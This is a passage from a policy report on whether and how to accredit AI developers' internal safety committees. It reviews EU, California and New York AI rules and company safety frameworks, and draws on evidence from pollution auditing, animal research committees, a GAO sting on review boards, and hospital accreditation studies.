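FINRA is also stronger than the comparison suggests. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Like FINRA, the planned AI body has industry funding and expertise, but so far it has no federal supervisor and no power to shut anyone out of the market. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

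Stigler's worry about who writes the standard has already come up. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez has an interest too, because he runs a competitor, but Stigler's theory predicts that the standard would harm competitors.

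### Europe's code

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

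That chapter contains the most detailed rules on internal responsibility in any of these documents. A signatory must assign four jobs:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk;
- managing the risks themselves;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- providing assurance that it is adequate.

For the first job, oversight, the code gives the example of a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, though an independent council would also qualify. A company therefore has to put someone in charge of oversight, but it doesn't have to create a safety committee, and the code doesn't prescribe voting rules or a veto for one. Separating the jobs is still useful because a head of product who also ran the assurance function would be assessing their own work, and a regulator could object to that without judging any particular model.

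Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Exceptions include cases where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or where a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. The evaluators examine the model, so they would learn about the company's committee only by accident.

The Commission's AI Office is the closest existing body to an accreditor. It receives each signatory's safety framework and a report on each covered model, including why the company considers the risk acceptable, and it can ask for more. But it issues no finding that a committee is fit for its job, so it has no approval to withdraw if the committee deteriorates.

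The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $900 million. If overriding a refusal were worth $300 million, as in the earlier example, and the Commission always imposed the maximum, the override would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed one in three. That is a much more serious threat than a private accreditor could make, but it applies only if the override breaks the Act, and a chief executive who overrules an advisory committee may well not have broken it.

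### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. As signed, the law requires each of these developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the developer handles catastrophic risk.

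The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the company's internal governance, its use of third parties to assess risk, and how the company manages dangers from internal use. The law therefore covers internal deployment, which many other rules do not. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of dangers from internal use.

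This is about half of Braithwaite's scheme, since no regulator has to approve the company's rules first. A company breaks the law if its framework gives a committee a veto over releases and management ignores it, but the same decision is lawful if the framework gives the chief executive the last word. Company lawyers would presumably see this as a reason to leave a veto out of the framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. That penalty alone would not deter a developer that stood to gain $300 million, even if detection were certain. The whistleblower provisions may matter more because they raise the chance of detection. The law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with regular updates to officers and directors. A committee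 member could use this channel if management had concealed their refusal, although the law doesn't require anyone to report an override as such.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, takes much the same approach as California's law. Developers must publish a framework and follow it. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agreed amendments also provide for an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office's staff could in time form views on what makes a good committee, whereas an attorney general who acts only on violations probably won't.

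Legislatures often amend AI laws, so some of these details may have changed since the governors signed the bills. Both states chose transparency as their basic approach. The public can read what a company promises about its internal review, and the state can act if the company breaks that promise.

### Private verifiers

In its early 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries caused by their models. The legislature passed a later version on 30 August 2026, leaving the decision to the governor. Virginia legislators took up the same idea, which also appears in a federal discussion draft from June 2026. Illinois's SB 315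 deals with third-party audits.

The legal defence gives companies a strong reason to keep their certificates, since losing one could cost a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit far more than a small fine would. The danger is that the certificate protects a company even when its inspector was lenient, which gives developers another reason to look for lenient inspectors.

An IVO could inspect a developer's safety committee, but the early text of SB 813 did not require the developer to have one. For a law like this to accredit committees, legislators would have to make a working committee a condition of certification and specify what the verifier should examine besides the committee's charter.

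### What the companies write about release decisions

The laws rely heavily on company frameworks, so it matters who makes the final decision under them. In the 2025 editions, it was almost always an executive.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, company leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of staff. The group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to deploy. On paper, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them.

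Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gives the deployment decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They share their reasoning with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that elects some of the directors. The policy also calls for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its own main procedures. Of the six frameworks' provisions, this review comes closest to an accreditor's inspection because it covers the company's conduct and not just a model. But the company commissions the review, and no certificate depends on the result.

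Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. An "appropriate governance body" within the company must find the case adequate before general release. The framework extends this kind of review to some large internal deployments. An internal safety committee could fill this role, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework's description of the body who sits on it or whether it has ever sent a safety case back.

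Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates make the final decision, with oversight from internal audit and the board. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a mixed group of reviewers assesses the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but doesn't describe a committee that approves releases.

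Companies rewrite these documents whenever they like, sometimes between one model and the next, so any of them may have changed. This is also a problem for accreditors, because if a committee's veto exists only in a policy that management can edit, management can remove the veto before the committee can use it. California's law requires the company to publish and explain material changes, which at least prevents it from removing the veto without disclosure.

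### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues (December 2025), grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The governance criteria include whether the board has a risk committee and whether anyone independent oversees the company's decisions.

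Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. The 52% figure is perhaps more useful to an accreditor, because a standard could require much more than any single company promises while including only commitments that at least one company has already put in writing.

The scores measure text, so a company would score well with a good description of a committee that never meets, and badly if it had a tough committee but never mentioned it. The scores also don't measure how often a committee refuses.

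The new laws may also make published frameworks a less reliable guide to how safety committees work. Once a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, every specific promise adds legal risk. The company then has a reason to replace "the safety committee must approve each release" with "appropriate leaders review each release", which is hard to break. Its score might fall because its lawyers had become more careful, even if the committee worked just as before. A required minimum for the committee's powers would remove some of this incentive, since companies could not escape that minimum by promising less.

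### Who must have what

The table gives the state laws in the form the governors approved in 2025, including New York's agreed amendments.

| Instrument | Must there be a committee? | Must there be an outside audit? | Does anyone certify the committee? | What happens if a company ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, an independent board committee, with no stated power over releases | Yes, of the controls | No | No penalty |
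| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No. Someone must oversee risk, and a board committee is one option | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | No | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act |
| California SB 53 | No. The company must describe its internal governance | No. The company must describe its use of third parties | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
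| New York RAISE Act | No. The approach is close to California's | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813, early 2025 form | No | Only if the developer seeks certification | No. The certificate covers the developer's safety practices | The developer goes without the legal defence |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled | It would set standards for certifying auditors | Not in the reported plan | Powers not settled |

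## Experiments that tested reviewers and auditors

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own external auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had hired and paid their own pollution auditors since 1996, when the state's High Court introduced the system. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the auditors' terms of work at about half the plants in a large sample, then measured how honest the auditors were under each set of terms.

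### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the old system, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, despite strict rules. The state's pollution regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

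This is discouraging for accreditation, because certificates and the threat of losing them are most of what a private accreditor has to offer.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new terms, which applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
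- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the measurements, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

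Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants on the old terms, where auditors did not expect a check. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old terms falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5% under the new terms.

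In the second year, 15 audit firms worked on both sets of terms at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants on the new terms. The difference was therefore not simply a result of the researchers recruiting more honest people. The extra income alone is also unlikely to explain it, since it would have made auditors more honest at every plant they visited.

About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at the plants on the new terms were also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than in the comparison group, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from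 zero, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Under the accord, an AI company faces no penalty for a bad audit, so it has equally little to fear.

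The new terms also did not stop plants from avoiding the audit altogether. Under both the old and new terms, roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the non-filers on the old terms included especially dirty plants.

### Which change did the work

Every plant on the new terms got all the changes, so the trial measured only their combined effect. Weaker evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy mattered. That pay began only in the second year, and reported pollution at the plants on the new terms, which had fallen through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing is consistent with an effect of the pay. The repeat checks may also have mattered by themselves. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate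 at plants on the old terms, perhaps because they now thought a check was possible there too.

Random assignment and central payment ran together from the start, so the data can't be used to separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With repeat checks alone, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. With higher pay alone, the auditor could keep the money and invent the readings as before. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

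Governments have since copied random assignment in particular. According to J-PAL, Gujarat made it compulsory in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) describes the same method in India's new national rules. If a legislature adopted random assignment for AI auditors without the repeat checks, it would be relying on the researchers' reasoning rather than their results.

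The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost an extra $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and they warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors in the longer run.

### One proposal, two committees

Many of the Gujarat auditors could have measured the pollution correctly but chose not to. A safety committee has a harder job, because it must decide whether a danger is acceptable, and even honest members may decide badly. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested this kind of judgement on 50 randomly chosen American animal care committees, the in-house bodies that must approve animal experiments.

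Each of 50 committees sent in the last three proposals on animal behaviour it had reviewed, and a second committee reviewed each of the 150 proposals again. The second committee could approve a proposal as written, approve it with conditions, ask for more information or reject it. Its verdicts were not statistically significantly related to the first committee's. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a 2001 journal note on the study, reports that agreement was no better than chance however severe the procedures were.

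Two committees can agree on most proposals and still agree no more often than chance. If each approved 90% of proposals at random, they would both approve 81% and both refuse 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Researchers therefore compare actual agreement with the agreement that the approval rates alone would produce. If actual agreement is no higher, knowing one committee's verdict doesn't help predict the other's.

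Competent committees should do better than that, because both are reacting to the same dangers. Take two committees that each refuse 80% of dangerous proposals and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones, with otherwise independent errors. If a share d of all proposals is dangerous, the covariance of their verdicts is

d(1−d)(0.8 − 0.1)².

This gives a correlation of about 0.31 when one proposal in ten is dangerous, but only about 0.1 when one in fifty is. A sample of 150 would be too small to distinguish 0.1 from zero, so two good committees can look unreliable if almost all the proposals they review are safe.

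That excuse doesn't fit the animal study very well. Reviewers judged 61% of the proposals to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, yet different reviewers objected to different proposals.

The second committees were also harsher. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees had approved 98% of their own institutions' proposals and rated them much more favourably than outside reviewers did. (At least one author was affiliated with the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, but the figures come from Plous and Herzog.) Capture would produce this pattern, but so would a home committee's knowledge of the laboratory, which might reassure it about things that looked alarming on paper. According to the journal note, the second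 committees' harsher opinions explain only some of the disagreement.

The study also can't show whether committees agree on the worst cases, because home committees had approved 98% of the 150 proposals and turned down only about three.

*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that Plous and Herzog found significant disagreement among reviewers on every aspect of the proposals they rated except how much pain the animals would suffer. Pain was the only aspect with detailed criteria for classifying it. It may also be easier to judge than the value of an experiment, but the result suggests that committees would agree more if a standard defined what counts as a severe risk.

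Varga also describes an earlier study in which Dresser (1989) gave four invented proposals to 32 animal care committees. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should change the procedures to reduce pain and distress, but they agreed less about how to judge whether using animals was justified at all. Similarly, members of an AI committee might well agree on extra monitoring for a model but not on whether the company should release it.

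### A fake device

Comparing committees' decisions can reveal inconsistency, but it can't identify which committee is wrong. That requires a proposal for which the correct decision is already known. In 2008, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, invented a proposal with a fictitious medical device company, a fictitious researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for surgeons to leave inside patients after an operation. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they based the study on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

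*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), the GAO's testimony to Congress, describes a test in which GAO investigators sent a study to three commercial IRBs, companies that review research for paying clients.

One board approved the study by seven votes to none. It asked for minor changes, such as a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow, and described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the gel for sale, and the board concluded that it did not need to assess the risk. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. The board never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application.

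The other two boards rejected the study. Their questions were so detailed that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, couldn't answer them and withdrew. One board member called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The investigators tested only three boards, and they picked ones with light paperwork. Even if they had drawn the three at random, one approval would fit a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to about 90%. The test proves that a working IRB could approve a dangerous study that two others refused, but it doesn't show how common such boards were.

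The experiment also shows that boards can agree and still be wrong. The three boards disagreed about the gel, and one of them was wrong. All three accepted the forged licence and the invented career that went with it. An accreditor that measured only how often committees agreed would give its highest score to a group that approved everything.

### A fake IRB

The investigators also set up a fake IRB with a website, a mailbox and advertisements that promised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve an extra clinic for a trial of invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. Its main selling points were speed and flexibility, which a lenient accreditor might also use to attract clients. Because the surgery trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency.

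It registered anyway, through an online form at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The fake device company then named the fake board in the written assurance it needed to qualify for federal research money. HHS approved the assurance without a phone call or a visit. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month and did not check whether the information was true. The law required HHS to consider whether each board was adequate for its work, but the office's director told the GAO that this would take more staff. Officials added that more checking wouldn't be worthwhile even if they had the resources, because they expected a fraud to come to light when the applicant asked for federal funds.

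But the investigators put the assurance number on their company's website, and people at one of the boards that rejected the gel said the number had made the company more credible. If an accreditor of AI safety committees relied on forms, its certificate could likewise lend credibility to a committee that existed only on paper. A site visit like AAHRPP's would presumably have revealed that the board was just a mailbox.

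### What happened to the board that said yes

The board that approved the gel was Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) reports that, after the agency found Coast had broken several rules, the company agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and let no new volunteers join ongoing ones. The about 300 studies it was overseeing could continue with the people already enrolled, and the agency had no specific knowledge that any of the studies was unsafe.

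Coast objected that the GAO had singled it out and committed fraud to do so. According to BioWorld, Coast also said that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Soon afterwards, Coast announced that it would close and hand its studies to other boards.

None of the three boards had AAHRPP accreditation, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews* reports that Coast had applied for it. Marjorie Speers, who ran AAHRPP, said accredited commercial boards were supposed to check investigators' credentials and that some even visited the sites. She had an interest in saying so, though she also thought some hospital boards could have made Coast's mistake. The investigators didn't send the gel to an accredited board, so the test provides no evidence on whether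 accreditation would have helped.

The regulator could be firm with Coast because other boards could take over its studies, whereas a rival company could not take over the work of an AI developer's committee.

### From hundreds of factories to a few developers

Under the accord, as in Gujarat before the trial, the company both chooses its auditor and pays it. The trial gives good reason to change both arrangements and to add repeat checks. But random assignment would achieve less among AI companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only three firms could competently audit six frontier developers, a random draw would still give each developer its preferred auditor a third of the time. Each auditor could also expect to work for every developer within a few years, and might hope to sell them other services in the meantime. A ban on such services would therefore matter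 more than it did in Gujarat.

Duflo and colleagues expected their design to need changes elsewhere. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in finance. Longer assignments would suit audits of AI developers, but would also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the staff. The researchers note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputation, but doubt, given recent American experience, that this is enough without a regulator.

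The repeat checks would be harder to copy. A second team could sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a comparable number. Such a team could also rerun a test on an AI model if the developer kept that exact version and gave the team the same access. It could confirm whether monitoring was switched on or whether the committee met before launch. Auditors could earn a bonus for getting such facts right, but not for judging correctly whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because no later measurement settles that.

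There are also too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose which three get new terms. Even if all three companies on new terms behaved better than all three on the old ones, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers would do better to randomise decisions within a company. If a committee handled 200 requests a year for new model permissions, an outside panel could review a random fifth of them, giving researchers 40 comparisons.

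Such a panel would also address a gap in the Gujarat evidence, which concerns outside auditors. An accreditor could adopt most of those terms for its own inspectors, but a company's safety committee consists largely of its employees, who would still be reviewing their colleagues' models even if they were assigned at random. The animal care committees also reviewed their colleagues' work, and outsiders judged more harshly than those committees did.

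## Whether accredited institutions perform better

Accreditation is common enough in animal research and medicine for researchers to compare accredited and unaccredited institutions. The results are mixed, and in animal research the accredited laboratories looked worse.

### Animal laboratories

AAALAC, the private body that accredits animal care programmes, gives accredited laboratories posters they can use to declare that they go beyond what the law requires. In *Does Accreditation by the Association for Assessment and Accreditation of Laboratory Animal*, Goodman, Chandna and Borch (2014) checked this claim against government records by counting how often US Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspectors cited each laboratory for breaking the Animal Welfare Act in fiscal years 2010 and 2011.

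The study started with all 1,230 registered research facilities and excluded those with no regulated animals, missing reports, lapsed registration or a change in accreditation. This left 315 accredited laboratories and 508 unaccredited ones. Over the two years, accredited laboratories averaged 2.13 citations and unaccredited ones 1.56, a difference of 37%. Adjusting for the number of regulated animals and for region (eastern laboratories get more citations) reduced the difference to 24%.

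Goodman and Chandna worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, and Borch was its paid consultant. Federal inspectors issued the citations, but the three researchers chose what to adjust for. AAALAC's executive director, Christian Newcomer, published *A Defense of Animal Welfare Accreditation* (2015) as a letter in Science and, with John McGlone, *Comment on AAALAC International and Compliance With Animal Welfare Laws* (2015) in the journal that had published the study. Goodman replied in *The Association for Assessment and Accreditation of Laboratory Animal Care International* (2015) that AAALAC had not seriously dealt with the criticisms of its programme.

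One might expect the extra citations to concern paperwork, since big institutions produce more of it. Mostly they didn't.

| Average citations per laboratory over two years | Unaccredited | Accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Animal husbandry | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Veterinary care | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Staff qualifications | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Oversight by the animal care committee | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Records and sanitation | 0.38 | 0.41 |

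These categories are only a rough guide to harm. Goodman and colleagues mention one veterinary citation for inadequate anaesthesia of as many as 50 goats during invasive surgery, while another in the same category might concern a missing document.

### How helpful accreditation can look harmful

A simple comparison of accredited and unaccredited laboratories can make accreditation look harmful even when it reduces violations, if the laboratories that seek it do riskier work. In a hypothetical group of 200 laboratories, half operate on animals and would each break the rules 20 times a year without accreditation, while the other half only observe animals and would each break them 5 times. Accreditation prevents a fifth of violations, which lowers the rates to 16 and 4. If 80 of the surgical laboratories and 20 of the observational ones get accredited, perhaps because their funders insist on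 it, the accredited laboratories average 13.6 violations a year and the unaccredited ones average 8.

The bias can also make accreditation look more effective than it is. Suppose instead that accreditation does nothing, but 100 of the laboratories are careful, with 5 violations each, and 100 are careless, with 20 each. Careful laboratories find the inspection easier to pass, so 80 of them apply, compared with only 20 of the careless ones. If every applicant passes, the accredited laboratories average 8 violations and the rest average 17, so accreditation appears to cut violations by about half.

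Researchers can find out which laboratories do surgery, so they can correct the first error by comparing those laboratories with each other. The second error is harder to correct because no register records which laboratories were careful before they applied for accreditation.

The first error could well explain the AAALAC result. Accredited laboratories held an average of 4,194 regulated animals, compared with 1,111 at the others. Per animal, the accredited laboratories did better, with about 0.5 citations per 1,000 animals compared with 1.4. This measure may not be fairer, because a single citation can cover a whole colony. The study also didn't adjust for species or type of experiment, and a laboratory that operates on monkeys has more ways to break the rules than one that keeps rabbits.

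*Rise's Data Sinks Industry's Narrative in Science Magazine* (2025), a newer count by the campaign group Rise for Animals, also makes no adjustment for laboratory size. It covers more than 14,000 inspection records from 2014 to 2025 and includes only the most serious citations, those for severe effects on an animal's health or well-being. Accredited laboratories made up about 42% of those inspected but received 485 of the 659 citations, nearly four times as many per laboratory as unaccredited ones. However, the accredited laboratories in the earlier study also held nearly four times as many animals each, so if that ratio still holds, size alone could account for the difference.

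Since 2019, another bias has favoured the accredited laboratories, because the USDA has inspected them less fully and so presumably found fewer problems. The Scientist's *USDA Only Carries Out Partial Inspections of Some Animal Labs* reports that the agency began only partially inspecting some facilities in February of that year, without announcing the change. Documents described by Harvard Law School show that these were the facilities with AAALAC accreditation, including any that AAALAC had put on probation for serious problems.

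If AI regulators exempted accredited companies from government checks, they would save money but lose the data they need to find out whether accreditation works.

### Hospitals and patient deaths

Hospitals provide a better measure of harm because deaths are hard to overlook. American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, can pay a private accreditor or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014.

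The study adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses and for the hospital's size, ownership, location and teaching status. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. For six types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were a little less likely to return within 30 days (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but patients rated those hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars compared with 3.4.

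Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is somewhat stronger than their results support. The difference in deaths among medical patients missed the strict significance threshold they had set because they were running several tests. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, and a benefit of that size would matter to patients.

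The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini defended accreditation against the study in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019). He pointed out that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing data don't record how sick a patient was on arrival. He also argued that the surgical result rested almost entirely on hip replacements, because small hospitals rarely perform most of the other operations.

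Lam and colleagues assumed that richer, better hospitals choose accreditation, a selection bias that would make accreditation look more effective than it is. Pellegrini thinks the bias runs the other way because accredited hospitals get harder cases. Statistical adjustment can't fully settle this, because the data contain no state-inspected hospitals that resemble a major teaching hospital. A comparison limited to hospitals with fewer than 100 beds would be more convincing, and the sample had plenty of them (1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected).

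Pellegrini then calculated that the differences amounted to 12,000 fewer deaths among about 3 million patients. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation assumes that accreditation caused the whole gap, and his own criticism of the data undermines that assumption.

Even a perfect version of this study would only compare private accreditation with government inspection. The state agencies usually inspect every year and without notice, whereas private accreditors may leave up to three years between visits. Most AI companies have neither kind of oversight for their safety committees, so accreditation could do more for them than it does for hospitals.

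The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. Lam and colleagues found no consistent difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which dominates the market, and those accredited by other private bodies. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, published in 2026, compares the Joint Commission's hospitals with those of a rival, DNV, on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests. DNV visits hospitals every year and the Joint Commission every 18 to 36 months, so more frequent visits had no obvious benefit.

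### The week the inspectors came

Researchers can also compare the same hospital during and outside inspections. The Joint Commission's visits are unannounced, so patients admitted during an inspection should be similar to those admitted shortly before or after it. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 Medicare admissions in inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, across 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

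Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the inspection-week patients. The researchers then picked inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the differences from random dates. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted death rate was 0.38 points lower during inspections, a larger difference than in the full sample.

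This design removes most of the selection problem, since each hospital's size, wealth and accreditation are the same in both periods. It doesn't show what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in a common hospital infection, deaths from cardiac arrest or two sets of patient safety measures. In *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the work, Miller reports that they suggested doctors and nurses were simply more vigilant while someone was watching.

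If being observed lowers deaths during inspection weeks, the benefit is brief, because a hospital inspected for one week every 18 to 36 months is observed about 1% of the time. There may also be a lasting benefit, but comparing inspection weeks with the surrounding weeks wouldn't show it, because it would lower deaths in both.

For an AI accreditor, the result supports unannounced visits and frequent small checks over one big visit every three years. It also suggests that inspectors will see a committee behaving better than usual. A committee that knows inspectors are coming can prepare far more than a hospital ward can, for instance by tidying its minutes or postponing an awkward case.

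### Before and after accreditation

Other researchers have followed hospitals as they became accredited. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) compares trends before and after accreditation with trends at other hospitals, and separately uses a regression that removes fixed differences between hospitals. Neither method showed significant overall gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, although one measure of bloodstream infections improved.

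Deaths in hospital may even have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had begun to attract sicker patients, which would be the same selection problem but starting after accreditation. But deaths from heart attacks also rose, and heart attack patients are severely ill at any hospital, so the researchers were unsure of the explanation.

Other studies find a benefit. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a 2021 South Korean study of heart attack patients, links accreditation to fewer short-term deaths, though not clearly to shorter stays. It compares different hospitals, so the result may reflect better hospitals being more likely to apply for accreditation.

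Reviews of the whole field lean the same way. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, covers 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Of these, 15 found positive effects, 5 found none, and no study reported an overall negative effect. Pellegrini cites a higher share from the Joint Commission, which counted 135 of 170 articles as favourable, but the Joint Commission sells accreditation. Neither count fixes the selection problem, because if most of the studies share a bias, adding them up makes the biased result look more certain without correcting it.

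Accreditation also seems to improve what the standards require more easily than it improves patient outcomes. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (2015) tracks a series of measures before and after an accreditation survey. Several patient safety measures improved, but mortality didn't change significantly. The paper attributes this largely to the standards, which cover structure and process but not the care that individual doctors give.

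Some infection measures rose after the survey, possibly because the hospital had become better at finding infections. An AI accreditor should expect that a developer whose committee sets up good incident reporting will probably record more incidents in its first year. Anyone who ranks companies by reported incidents would mark that developer down for reporting well.

### No comparison for the closest model

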